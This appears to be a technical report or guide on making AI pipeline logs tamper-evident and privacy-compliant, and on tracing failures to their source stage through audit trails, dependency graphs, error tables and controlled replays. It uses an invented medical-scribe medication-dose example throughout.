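Logs can have gaps without any dishonesty. SWE-agent, which repairs software, rejects any reply that contains several tool calls, and it records neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, its records omitted tool calls, either for this reason or because of an invalid argument. An investigator reading one of these logs could wrongly conclude that the model never attempted a step.

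Careful reading is a weak safeguard against tampering. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

### Signatures, timestamps and outside records

Creating a digital signature requires a secret key, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An outsider who edits a signed record can't produce a valid new signature, but the vendor can because it has the secret key.

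*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, by Schneier and Kelsey, describes a way to limit what an intruder can do with a stolen key. After each record, the logging machine replaces its authentication key with a hash of that key and destroys the old one. A trusted machine elsewhere knows the first key and can recompute the rest. An intruder who steals the current key can't recover earlier keys to forge older records, but can still delete the newest records. Ma and Tsudik address this by combining the signatures of all records into one, from which an intruder can't remove the newest signatures. With either method, entries that the machine writes after the break-in can't be trusted.

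An outside timestamp can also expose changes made by the vendor. The vendor sends its newest digest, such as c94d, to an independent service, which signs it together with the time. Because c94d depends on all three records, the vendor cannot later rewrite any of them and still match it. Records made after the latest timestamp are not yet protected. The hospital could also keep each day's final digest and record count, which would reveal missing records, but it would need a full copy of the log to restore them.

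Outside digests also prevent the vendor from keeping two valid logs and showing a different one to each party. Bindschaedler and colleagues detected such a split only when they published digests on a public blockchain. They put the cost of publishing one digest for every 100 events at $2.30 per 100,000 events. They recommend a blockchain mainly for parties that have not agreed on a neutral intermediary. A hospital and its vendor can name a timestamping service in their contract, which is probably simpler than using a blockchain.

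Detecting events that the vendor never logged requires a record that the vendor doesn't write. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives the example of an agent that sends email. Its log can be checked against the mail gateway's log, since every outgoing message must pass through the gateway. The hospital could similarly compare the scribe's stage 4 records with the chart software's own audit log. Every chart change under the scribe's account should have a matching stage 4 record, and every recorded change should appear in the chart. This comparison would not test the records of the first three stages.

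Dai and colleagues used a separate program to record the traffic between the harness and the model, and the processes that ran on the machine. Using comparison rules fixed before the test, they checked logs against this record and detected 64 of 66 planted alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. The program that Chen and colleagues used to copy requests for their benchmark could do the same in a scribe if someone other than the vendor controlled it.

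### An audit trail that includes human decisions

Ojewale and colleagues propose a three-layer architecture for a hash-chained trail that combines technical events with the decisions of the people who approved them.

In the "capture" layer, small programs called emitters report events such as a training run, a changed prompt template or a request to the model. People enter their decisions through a separate tool. The "store" layer keeps these events and decisions in an append-only chain, optionally with a signature from each organization. In the "use" layer, auditors verify the chain, filter it to reconstruct the history of one deployment, compare releases and export evidence, and the system can log those exports.

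Every event has the same core fields. The release of the scribe's medication prompt might produce this one:

| Field | Invented value |
|---|---|
| event_id, timestamp | ev-3107, October 5, 2026, 09:12 |
| system, actor | Scribe release tool, head of clinical informatics |
| event_type | Approval |
| model_id, dataset_id, deployment_id | scribe-2026-10, dose-tests-4, adult-primary-care |
| details | Prompt version 12, reason for approval, conditions, link to test report |
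| prev_hash, curr_hash | a61c, e07b |
| sig (optional) | The hospital's signature |

An "Approval" might authorize a dataset, a model version or a wider rollout. A "RiskWaiver" permits an exception to a standard control for a limited time or scope, and an "Attestation" states, for example, that the evaluation is complete. Each one lists the person responsible, the reason, the systems it covers, any conditions and the supporting documents. If a manager had skipped the tests on patients with changed doses to meet a deadline, a waiver would show who allowed it and for how long.

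The core fields are better suited to recording a model's history than to tracing one wrong output. They include no trace or stage identifier, so a team would have to put these in the "details" field. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that systems with several components need synchronized schemas and a way to link events across components.

Organizations that won't share their logs can exchange signed pointers to them. A model provider could publish a pointer containing the location and identifier of its log, the identifier of one event, and a few harmless fields such as the model version and file digests. A hospital using the model can cite that event in its own trail and check that the provider's record matches. The pointer doesn't give the hospital access to the provider's test results.

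An audit trail shows the order of events but not what caused them. If version 12 went live on Monday and wrong doses began on Tuesday, the trail could not show whether version 12 was responsible, because the provider might also have updated the model on Monday night.

Ojewale and colleagues also built a prototype, an open-source Python library, which shows that developers can add this kind of logging to common training and web software with little code. It records decisions in the same hash-chained file as technical events and includes a program that verifies the chain. They report no measurements of speed, storage or tamper detection, and they did not test whether the trail helps investigators. The prototype has no encryption or access controls. For requests to a deployed model, it keeps only digests and an optional short preview. These would not show whether stage 2 of the scribe had received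 both doses. They also say that replaying the chain can confirm that nobody truncated the trail, but an auditor could not tell that the newest records were missing without a digest or count kept outside the log.

Ortiz-Gárces, Palacios and colleagues provide some of the missing measurements in *Large-scale conversational data auditability via cryptographic commitments and hash-chained audit-ledger verification* (2026). They divided three public collections of chatbot conversations into 3,971,887 units, most of them a single prompt and its response. They replaced each unit's text with digests and grouped the results into chained blocks of 1,000.

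The text took up 11,900 MiB, the digest records 1,473 MiB, and the chain, with an index for locating individual records, another 381 MiB. A team that wants to diagnose failures would have to keep the original text as well, so the digests would add to its storage.

The researchers then tampered with a smaller chain of 139,258 records in eight ways, such as breaking links and reordering blocks. Their verifier detected all eight and accepted the untouched version. Because the researchers chose the manipulations themselves, this tests whether the software works but doesn't estimate how often it would catch a real attacker. They acknowledge that without a trusted outside digest, their method can show only that the chain is internally consistent.

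The study also compared ordinary digests with keyed ones. An ordinary digest can reveal a short text. If the text is a dose of lisinopril, for example, anyone can hash every plausible dose and see which result matches. A keyed digest also depends on a secret key, so people without the key cannot make this comparison. Using keyed digests slowed record creation by 14% and did not measurably affect verification.

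### What privacy costs the investigator

An investigator needs the transcript to tell whether stage 1 transcribed the dose incorrectly or stage 2 selected the wrong one. Chen and colleagues' tests showed how much harder attribution becomes without inputs. But a transcript may also contain the patient's name, her other illnesses and anything she said about her family. Each way of limiting access makes some failures harder or impossible to diagnose.

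| Technique | What the log keeps | What nobody can diagnose |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction before logging | Text without names, dates and similar details | Errors that involve the removed details |
| Tokenized identifiers | Text with a consistent stand-in for each patient | Errors caused by the original identifier, such as two similar names, once the key to the stand-ins is gone |
| Encryption with separate keys | All the text, for people with the keys | Nothing while the keys exist, but every failure that depends on the text if they are lost |
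| Split stores | Metadata in one place and text in another | Nothing while both exist, though people with only the metadata will miss plausible wrong values |
| Short retention of full text | All the text, for perhaps 30 days | Text-dependent failures that come to light later |

Redaction can remove the evidence of an error. Suppose the patient says, "My March prescription was 20 milligrams and my June one was 10." If redaction removes the months, an investigator cannot tell which dose is current, so stage 2's choice of 20 mg looks reasonable. Rerunning stage 2 on the redacted transcript would also give it a different input from the one it first received.

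Tokenized identifiers preserve more information. If "patient-381" replaces a patient's name everywhere, an investigator can still see that her data ended up in patient-907's note. But a rare illness or an unusual job may identify her anyway. The hospital needs the list linking tokens to names if it wants to warn affected patients, so it should store that list separately instead of destroying it.

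If a log is encrypted, people can verify it without being able to read it. Schneier and Kelsey compute their chain over the encrypted records and give each record its own key. In a similar scheme by Bindschaedler and colleagues, an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives only three keys. This works well when the investigator knows which visit to open. Finding all the other patients with two doses would require decrypting many visits, which somebody would have to authorize.

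Ojewale and colleagues favor storing text and metadata separately, but if the text store deletes its contents before the metadata store does, the remaining pointers refer to text that no longer exists.

Short retention most damages investigations that start late, such as the fictional NoteAssist review, which began months after the rollout. A team can keep a visit's text longer when a clinician complains or edits the draft, but this doesn't help with errors nobody noticed. Keeping only the short outputs of stages 2 to 4 would show that 20 mg first appeared in stage 2, but not whether the transcript contained the new dose.

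For a medical scribe, encrypted text in a separate store seems the best choice, because it limits who can read the evidence without destroying it. Redaction is better suited to copies that leave the hospital, such as examples of errors requested by a vendor's developers.

### Deleting text from an append-only log

European data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to have their data erased, with exceptions such as records that another law requires an organization to keep. An append-only log does not allow anyone to remove a record. Both requirements can be met if the chain contains only a digest of the patient's text:

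1. The system encrypts the text of each visit with its own key and stores it outside the chain.
2. The chain record holds a digest of the encrypted text.
3. To delete the text, the hospital destroys the key and, where possible, the encrypted text.
4. The system adds a new record stating when the deletion happened and who authorized it.

The chain still verifies because none of its existing records has changed. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a similar design, which clears old encrypted content, keeps the digests, and records the deletion. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) points out that destroying the key also makes backup copies unreadable, including those the operator cannot rewrite.

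Deleting an event by destroying its key can fail if software can regenerate the key. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive each event's key from a key for its whole batch, so the operator also has to destroy or replace the batch key, taking care not to lose the other events.

Even after the transcript is deleted, "lisinopril, currently 20 mg" may remain in stage 2's output, stage 3's input and the draft. *Forget the Lineage*, which concerns the memory of AI agents, identifies such derived data as the hard part of erasure. In a pipeline, the trace identifier can help locate it. The deletion record must not preserve the data either. According to *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026), Belgian regulators reprimanded an organization in 2022 for logging too much information about erasure requests.

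It is less clear whether keeping the remaining digest is lawful. In its 2026 guidelines on blockchain, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) calls for data minimization, limits on storage and effective rights to erasure. According to PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain*, the guidelines treat even a hash of personal data as personal data. Bindschaedler and colleagues write that whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy, and how easily the remaining metadata can be linked to a person.

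## Tracing a wrong result back through the log

Three weeks after the visit, a pharmacist asks why the patient's lisinopril dose went from 10 mg to 20 mg. If the log is intact, an investigator can trace the dose by hand in seven steps.

| Step | In the lisinopril case |
|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the failure | On the recording, the patient says she now takes 10 mg |
| 2. Retrieve the trace | All four stages have complete records under visit-7c41 |
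| 3. Rule out infrastructure and version changes | No errors, retries or missing text, but version 12 of the medication prompt was fairly new |
| 4. Judge each output against its input | Stage 1 matches the recording, stage 2 chose the old dose, stage 3 copied its instruction, and stage 4 ignored the chart's 10 mg |
| 5. Mark the first wrong stage | Stage 2 |
| 6. Check whether a later stage should have caught the error | Stage 4 had both doses and gave no warning |
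| 7. Look for the same pattern in other traces | Other visits in which a patient mentions two doses of one drug |

The first step can make the rest unnecessary, because some reported failures aren't failures. *SatIR* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stanford system that searches for clinical trials a patient could join. In 74 cases, a rival system found a trial that SatIR had missed and that a language model, acting as judge, rated suitable. The researchers reviewed these cases by hand and found that 17 were either judge errors or impossible to resolve. The recording is a better check on the lisinopril dose than the chart, and the patient can say what she takes.

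Step 3 matters because a fault in the surrounding software can look like a model's mistake. *AgentEval* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports several examples from a four-month trial with three engineering teams. One team replaced a structured prompt with a looser one, and its customer service agent got worse at filling in the details for account lookups. Another agent wrote worse database queries after the model's provider updated the model. A bug that cut off text in the step that retrieved company policies caused 23% of the customer service agent's failures. Someone who skipped step 3 might have concluded that the model was ignoring the policies.

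Comparing the failed trace with a recent successful one for a similar request can quickly show changes in versions, settings and input lengths. If a version change caused the failure, the stage it affected still needs repair, but the fix may be quick. If wrong doses began with version 12 of the stage 2 prompt, for example, the team can restore version 11 the same day.

In step 4, working forward from stage 1 is safer than working back from the wrong entry. *FALAT* (2026), a paper on tracing agent failures, points out that later symptoms can obscure the true source of an error. An investigator who started at the chart entry would see that stage 4 didn't act on the 10 mg and might stop there. Stage 4's lack of a warning still belongs in the diagnosis, as a second defect if its contract required it to compare doses and as a suggested improvement if it didn't. The conclusion about stage 2 is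 still a judgment based on reading the log, which the team can test by running the stage again.

For step 7, *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals, and how is it performed?* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) recommends that an expert in the subject first read at least 30 traces and note the first failure in each. The expert sorts the notes into categories and counts them. An AI agent then searches the remaining traces for likely examples, and the expert accepts or rejects each one. This continues until new traces stop revealing new kinds of failure. The suggested pool of about 100 varied traces is a rule of thumb.

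When the pattern is already known, the search can be narrower. *NSIDDx* (2026), a paper on software that suggests diagnoses, found 26 cases in which the software recorded a symptom as present after the patient had explicitly denied it. In the lisinopril case, the investigator would look for every transcript with two doses of one drug, including visits where the scribe chose correctly and visits before version 12. The investigator would need the correct visits to calculate how often stage 2 makes the mistake, and the earlier visits to tell whether the new prompt made it more common.

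### Binary search

Judging every output is quick with four stages but slow with an agent that took 100 steps. Binary search needs far fewer judgments. The investigator checks the output halfway through the run. If it is wrong, the error began in the first half; otherwise, it began in the second. Repeating this on the half with the error finds the faulty step among 100 in at most seven checks. *DCFA* (2026) describes a version in which a language model starts with the full log and decides which half contains the fault.

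Unlike step 4, binary search requires the investigator to decide whether an output is right, regardless of whether it follows from its input. Stage 3 copied "20 mg" faithfully from its instruction, but the investigator must still count that output as wrong, because counting it as right would move the search on to stage 4.

The method assumes that once an output is wrong, all later outputs are wrong too. This pipeline of eight stages breaks the assumption:

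| Stage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose in the output | right | right | wrong | wrong | right | right | wrong | wrong |

Stage 5 repairs the error from stage 3, and stage 7 makes a new one. A binary search finds a wrong output at stage 4, a correct one at stage 2, and a wrong one at stage 3. It ends at stage 3, although stage 7 caused the error in the final dose.

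A checker who asks only whether each output is true can miss omissions. In Bu and colleagues' math pipeline, such a checker would pass the accurate but incomplete list of quantities and then look for the error in later stages. The checker also has to ask whether each output still contains what the later stages need. Some intermediate outputs, such as a half-finished search, may be impossible to mark right or wrong.

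Binary search is most reliable when the investigator can follow one value, such as a dose, from stage to stage. Before accepting the result, the investigator should read the outputs of the stages after the suspected one to check that none of them corrected the error.

### How often later stages repair or damage an answer

Barrak's tests of a pipeline with a planner, an executor and a critic give some idea of how often this happens. Each stage sees the earlier stages' answers before giving its own, and the critic's answer is final. Barrak ran eight arrangements of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 673 questions from three collections, covering programming, logic and standardized exams.

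A stage "repairs" an answer if it changes a wrong one to the right one, and "harms" it if it does the opposite. When the final answer is wrong, Barrak attributes the failure to the last stage that harmed the answer, or to the planner if no stage did. This rule correctly identifies the critic when the executor repairs the planner's mistake and the critic then harms the answer. It is less fair when the planner picks one wrong option and the executor switches to another, because it attributes the failure to the planner even though the executor made its own mistake.

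| Model | Repairs as executor | Harms as executor | Repairs as critic | Harms as critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.27% | 0.25% | 2.66% | 0.25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.01% | 0.25% | 3.04% | 1.90% |
| GPT-4o | 2.28% | 1.33% | 5.20% | 0.89% |

Barrak does not state what these are percentages of. All twelve work out to whole numbers of questions if they are percentages of all the exam questions the model handled in that role, including those where the previous answer was already right. If so, a model's repair rate depends partly on how many mistakes it received. Claude sometimes worked as executor after GPT-4o, which got 40.49% of the exam questions wrong as planner. Gemini never followed GPT-4o as executor, so it had fewer errors to repair.

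A binary search can point to the wrong step in a failed run only if one step repaired the answer and a later step damaged it again. In a pipeline this short, that happens only if the critic harms an answer that the executor has just repaired. The critics harmed at most 1.9% of answers, so such runs must have been rare. An agent that takes 100 steps has many more chances to repair its work and then damage it again.

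A scribe has no answer key that fits every stage's output, so Barrak's rule would work there only if a person or another model first judged each output separately.

### Following dependencies

When a pipeline branches, the order in which stages ran is a poor guide to the source of an error. If a scribe prepared medications and lab orders in parallel, a wrong lab order could not have come from the medication instruction, even if the instruction came first. AgentEval therefore arranges the steps of a run in a graph, with an arrow from each step to every step that used its output.

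Guo and colleagues use the language model GPT-4o to score each step from 1 to 5. It scores the plan against the user's request and later steps against the input they received. A step fails if it scores below a threshold, which is 3.0 for most types of step. The program then checks the steps that supplied the failed step's input. If they all passed, it marks the failed step as a root cause. If any failed, it traces the failure to the one with the lowest score.

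Guo and colleagues tested AgentEval on agents for customer service, data analysis and document processing. In 150 runs with human labels, it identified the root cause correctly 72% of the time. The same judge with the same scoring instructions but no graph was correct 38% of the time. Human experts agreed with each other 81% of the time, which the researchers treat as the ceiling.

With the graph, the judge also found 89% of the steps that humans considered failures, compared with 67% without it. This is probably because the graph gives the judge the relevant input for each step.

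In the 450 test runs, 847 steps failed, but only 312 of them were root causes. The other 63% failed because of an error in an earlier step. An investigator who treated every failed step as a separate fault would have counted 2.7 times as many faults as there were.

AgentEval's wrong attributions fall into three groups. In 41% of them, separate upstream faults met at one step, which a rule that follows only the lowest score handles poorly. In 33%, the true source was at least three steps back. In the other 26%, the source scored just above the threshold and so counted as a pass. Most wrong attributions were still useful, since 72% were within one step of the true source. Choosing the lowest score anywhere upstream raised accuracy to 75%, but it also raised the rate of false attributions from 6% to 14%. Engineers found it especially disruptive to be sent to a distant step that had nothing to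 do with the failure.

In the lisinopril case, AgentEval would probably list two root causes rather than one. Stage 2 would fail because it selected the old dose, and stage 3 would pass because it copied its instruction accurately. If the judge detected the 10 mg in the chart, stage 4 would fail too. Because stage 3 had passed, the program would not connect this failure to stage 2. The result would match the investigator's notes.

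Accuracy was lower on tasks from outside the organization, at 61% for simulated retail service, 55% for airline service and 52% for code repair. In the trial with engineering teams, the median time to find a root cause fell from 4.2 hours to 22 minutes. The 4.2-hour figure comes from engineers' recollections and the 22-minute figure from system logs that may leave out the start of an investigation, so the real improvement may be smaller.

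### From single diagnoses to an error table

A single diagnosis identifies a repair for one failure. A table of many diagnoses, grouped by component, helps a team decide which repair to make first. SatIR's developers could build one because of how the system works. Language models translate each trial's entry criteria and each patient's record into formal conditions, and a database compares the two. The system stores every condition, so a reviewer can find the one that wrongly excluded a patient. This is how Zhou and colleagues sorted the 57 confirmed failures:

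| Component | Failures | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the patient's record | 14 | The software misreads or misses a fact about the patient |
| Reading the trial's criteria | 13 | It confuses "more than 15" with "15 or more" |
| Interpreting vague evidence | 8 | The record mentions "appendicitis" and the trial requires "acute appendicitis" |
| Interpreting missing evidence | 6 | It treats a condition as absent because the record doesn't mention it |
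| Other | 16 | Various, including deliberate limits of the design |

Most of these categories lead to a specific repair. If the software confuses "more than 15" with "15 or more," correcting the rule fixes the error in every trial that uses the same kind of criterion. According to SatIR's *Failure Case Analysis*, such a repair does not require re-evaluating all the data. That seems too optimistic, because changing a rule can also break matches that were correct.

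The table covers only trials that the rival system found. If both systems missed a suitable trial, nobody noticed, so the true mix of errors may differ.

Raw counts can also mislead because some components run more often than others. Suppose the scribe handles 1,000 visits. Stage 2 runs once per visit and is the first wrong stage 30 times. Stage 3 runs once per instruction, or 6,000 times, and is the first wrong stage 60 times. Stage 3 has twice as many errors, but its error rate is 1%, compared with 3% for stage 2. The counts show how many errors a perfect repair would remove. The rates are better for judging how well each stage works, or for noticing that one got worse after an update.

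hamel.dev's *How do I evaluate agentic workflows?* recommends a more detailed table, in which each row is the last step that succeeded and each column is the first that failed. In its example of an agent that queries databases, 12 failures occur between writing a query and running it, while another pair of steps has only 2. For this to locate faults, "succeeded" has to mean that the output was correct. If it means only that the step finished, a badly written query will count as a success for the step that wrote it and a failure for the step that ran it.

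It should also be clear whether one failure can appear in several categories. *NSIDDx* gives its results as shares of all cases, which avoids the problem with raw counts. But in one group of 500 cases, the shares for its four categories add up to 138%. The categories therefore overlap, and the shares can't show how many failures a single repair would remove.

### When early failures hide later ones

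A table of first failures contains little information about the last stages, because few runs reach them without an earlier error. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide an extreme example in *ClinLens*. They gave AI agents hospital data such as notes, X-rays and heart recordings, and asked for analyses centered on a particular patient. An agent had to link each item to the right patient and episode of care, such as a hospital admission, before calculating anything.

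The researchers ran ten combinations of models and agent software on 101 tasks, which produced 1,010 records. A program ran checks on each record in a fixed order, and the researchers counted the first check the record failed.

| Check, in order | Records that reached it | First failures | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable output files ("artifacts") | 1,010 | 78 | 7.7% |
| Right patient | 932 | 33 | 3.5% |
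| Right episode of care | 899 | 840 | 93.4% |
| Right time window | 59 | 2 | 3.4% |
| Valid analysis | 57 | 57 | 100% |

Matching the episode was the main obstacle, since only 59 records passed that check and the two before it. Some agents, for example, linked the same chest X-ray to several admissions. The analysis check accounted for only 57 first failures, compared with 840 for episode matching, but every record that reached the analysis check failed it. A team that repaired only the episode matching might therefore get no additional valid results.

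Zhu and colleagues warn that the check a record fails first depends on the order of the checks, and that early failures can hide later defects. Only 59 records reached the time check, so its two failures do not show that the agents handled time well. Those 59 may also be unusual, so the 3.4% and the 100% might not apply to the other records. The researchers chose tasks that had been difficult for agents, which makes the failure rates higher than in ordinary use.

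Counting every failed check can exaggerate the number of separate faults. If an agent selects the wrong admissions, that one mistake can also make it fail the checks on timing, evidence and analysis. An investigator can assess the later stages more fairly by judging each one against the input it received, as in step 4, but this may not show how a stage that received bad input would have handled good input.

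Some faults do not produce a wrong result. Zhu and colleagues' 1,260 records, which include the prediction tasks, contained 194 correct final answers, but only 83 came from work that passed every check. In the other 111, the answer was right even though the agent had, for example, used the wrong episodes or built an inadequate prediction model. A team that opens traces only after complaints would miss such faults. If stage 2 of the scribe always chose the first dose it found in the transcript, every patient who mentioned the current dose first would still get a correct entry.

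## Testing a suspected stage by running it again

The investigator suspected stage 2 after reading the log, but the log doesn't rule out a fault in stage 3. Stage 3 received "20 mg" and wrote "20 mg", so it appears to have copied the dose it was given. The log would be the same if stage 3's prompt included a sample entry for lisinopril 20 mg and the model reproduced that sample regardless of its instruction. In that case, repairing stage 2 would leave the dose at 20 mg.

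The investigator can test stage 3 by giving it an instruction with 10 mg in it and seeing what it writes. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call an attribution based only on logs an "untested hypothesis". Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that someone reading a finished run cannot distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it. An intervention can distinguish them because it changes the suspected cause and keeps everything before it the same.

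### Replays and control replays

A replay restores the pipeline to a recorded point, changes one thing or nothing, and runs it on from there. A control replay changes nothing, and shows how often the pipeline would have succeeded on a second try anyway. To test stage 2, the investigator would:

1. restore the pipeline to the moment when stage 2 had finished and stage 3 had not yet started;
2. replace stage 2's output with "lisinopril, currently 10 mg";
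3. run stages 3 and 4, and check the dose in the draft;
4. repeat this 20 times, because the models' outputs vary;
5. run 20 control replays from the same point, with the recorded "20 mg" left in place.

*effect of the correction = success rate with the correction − success rate of the control replays*

The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Replay | Stage 2's output | Drafts with the right dose |
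|---|---|---|
| Control | "lisinopril, currently 20 mg" | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Corrected | "lisinopril, currently 10 mg" | 18 of 20 (90%) |

The correction raises the success rate by 80 percentage points. With 20 replays of each kind, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52 to 90 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. In the two control replays that succeeded, stage 4 detected the chart's 10 mg and kept it. In the two corrected replays that failed, stage 3 left the dose field empty.

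Without control replays, an investigator can easily mistake a lucky rerun for a repair. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, collected 536 failed runs of three multi-agent systems on web tasks. When they simply restarted each task, up to three times, 6.90% of the failures became successes. They also repeated 54 successful runs three times each, and 39 of them failed at least once.

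Some reruns succeeded by luck without repairing anything. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. The system still hadn't found the weather records on a rerun, but it produced the accepted answer, 30%, with a note that it relied on general historical patterns.

Each suspected stage needs its own control replays. If the investigator restarted the scribe from stage 1, stage 2 would also run again and might pick 10 mg by luck, which would make the transcription look responsible. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes the same problem in agents, where rerunning an irrelevant early step also reruns the step that matters. Control replays from the same starting point rerun the same later stages, so subtracting their success rate removes this effect.

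In another test that changes nothing, Shah discards a step's output and runs the model again on the same input. For stage 2, this would show how often the model gets the dose wrong. If stage 2 wrote 10 mg in 19 of 20 new attempts, the original error was rare, and the team would need many visits to tell whether a new prompt helped. If it kept writing 20 mg, the team could reproduce the failure and work on it.

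### What the 80 points establish

The result rules out the idea that stage 3 writes 20 mg whatever it receives. It also shows that stages 3 and 4 usually carry a correct dose into the draft, so a better output from stage 2 would probably have put the correct dose in this visit's draft.

Getting the right dose after correcting stage 2's output doesn't prove that the error began there. Replacing stage 4's output with 10 mg would also give the right dose in 20 of 20 replays, because that output is the draft. Deleting "I used to take 20 milligrams of lisinopril" from the transcript would probably work too, although stage 1 transcribed the visit correctly. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) gives the example of an agent that skips a refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Either making the agent read the policy or correcting the amount could repair the run.

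A successful correction shows where the run could still be saved, which may not be where it went wrong. The case against stage 2 depends on two findings together: its output was wrong although its input was adequate, and correcting that output changed the result.

The replays also don't show why stage 2 chose the old dose. The investigator can rerun stage 2 alone with one change at a time, such as version 11 of the prompt instead of version 12, or a transcript in which the patient mentions the current dose first.

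Once the team has a repair, it can turn the recorded visit into a permanent test. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) describe software that takes some steps of a recorded run from the log and runs the others live with new code. They tried it on six small incidents with simulated models. In one, a trading tool was asked to sell about $1,000 of shares but sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. In all six, the faulty code failed the test and the repaired code passed. When the test took every step from the log, both versions failed, because the repaired code never ran.

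A test built from a recording covers only the input in that recording. Chawla and Koul made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, and no test built from the six recordings could detect 110 of them. Likewise, replaying the lisinopril visit would not show how a new prompt handles a patient who takes 10 mg in the morning and 20 mg at night.

### Experiments with single corrections

Canale and Soulis used replays to measure how well language models diagnose failures. Small "worker" models handled tasks in the simulated back office of an online retailer, such as compensating customers for late deliveries. The researchers selected 62 repeatable failures, in which the worker failed at least two of three attempts and control replays succeeded at most 20% of the time.

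Thirteen models each received the complete record of every failed run, which averaged 66 steps. They were told that the run had failed but not why, and had to name one step and a replacement action for it. In each of five replays, a program restored the state before that step, substituted the new action and let the worker continue. It also ran five control replays from the same step with the worker's original action.

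The highest-scoring model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 40 to 63. The lowest-scoring model, Claude Haiku 5.5, raised it by 32.3 points. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking is weak evidence that any model is better than another. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting, and Haiku's score rose to 47.4 at that setting.

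Subtracting the success rate of the control replays moved DeepSeek V4 Pro from fourth place to ninth. Its raw success rate was 53.2%, but it tended to choose steps from which the worker sometimes recovered without help, so its score after subtraction was 42.3 points.

In one failed run, the worker had sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation for late deliveries. The models proposed corrections at several steps:

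| Correction | Models | Corrected replays that succeeded | Control replays that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a better email | 9 | 5 of 5 for seven models, 4 of 5 for two | 1 of 5 |
| Look up an order earlier in the run | 3 | 3 of 5 for two models, 1 of 5 for one | 0 of 5 |
| Change the refund just before the email | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The last correction broke a run that might have recovered. It came only one step before the best correction, and it would have seemed nearly right under a scoring rule that measures distance from the labeled step.

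Five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model in any replay. Some failures contain several independent mistakes, so repairing them would require correcting several steps at once.

The method is less useful when failures are hard to repeat. With a stronger worker, Qwen 3.8 Flash, 210 attempts produced only three repeated failures, and control replays of these succeeded 60% to 80% of the time, which leaves little room for a correction to show an effect. The main results also come from a single simulated business, and one worker model produced 41 of the 62 failures.

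Luan and colleagues compared targeted corrections with unguided reruns on their 536 failures. Their system, SymTrace, replays a run up to a step that shows signs of trouble, adds guidance about the problem and lets the run continue live. One such attempt repaired 20.15% of the failures, while up to three unguided reruns repaired 6.90%. Replaying to a random step without guidance repaired 3.73%.

The targeted method chose a better step and supplied better guidance, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. The comparison also had no replays from the same steps without guidance, so some of the 20.15% may be due to chance.

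DoVer, a system by Ma and colleagues, tests a suspected cause of failure by editing an agent's plan or the instructions that agent gives to another. It splits a failed run into separate attempts at the task, identifies a suspected mistake in each, and runs each correction three times.

| Tasks | Runs that succeeded after a correction | Cause confirmed | Partly confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
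|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web research (AssistantBench) | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| Questions for AI assistants (GAIA, mixed difficulty) | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| Easiest GAIA questions | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| Math problems (GSMPlus) | 49.0% | – | – | – | – |

Ma and colleagues count a cause as confirmed if at least two of the three runs succeed. They count it as refuted if the agents carry out the correction in at least two runs but make little or no progress. Most of the other cases are inconclusive, often because the agents didn't carry out the correction. In one case, the correction required a web-browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for that. After the researchers added such a tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer could solve three cases that had been inconclusive.

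A failed replay is weak evidence that the suspected step didn't cause the failure, unless someone checks that the correction took effect. The scribe avoids much of this problem because the investigator replaces a value directly instead of trying to get a model to produce it.

DoVer's success rates probably somewhat overstate how well it diagnoses failures. They don't subtract the success rate of control replays, and the model that wrote the corrections could see the right answer to the task.

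### When a replay differs from the original run

A replay can mislead if it starts from a slightly different state than the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in a simulated environment where tools failed at random, in either 5% or 20% of calls. A fixed script chose the actions, so no language model added variation. At each of 24 points, they saved a snapshot, restored five identical copies of it, and compared each copy's continuation with that of the original run.

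In a version of the test where every process started with a known seed, the five copies agreed with one another in all 24 cases. But they differed from the original run in 9 cases at the lower failure rate and in 20 at the higher one.

The cause was the random number generator. A program usually takes its random numbers from a fixed sequence chosen by a seed. The original run had already used part of its sequence when the researchers took the snapshot, but the snapshot didn't include the position it had reached. All five copies therefore started the sequence from the beginning and drew the same wrong numbers. When the researchers restored the position as well, all 24 cases matched the original run.

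An investigator who checked only whether replays agreed with one another would have missed this. Checking the final result would not have helped either, because the script retried failed tools and always ended with the same grade. Investigators have to compare the replay with the original run step by step.

A replay may differ from the original run even when the two appear to match. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed 71 failed runs of an agent that used simulated apps. With the recorded settings, 42 replays matched the original outputs, database changes and test results, compared with 68 when they reset the random number generator before every step.

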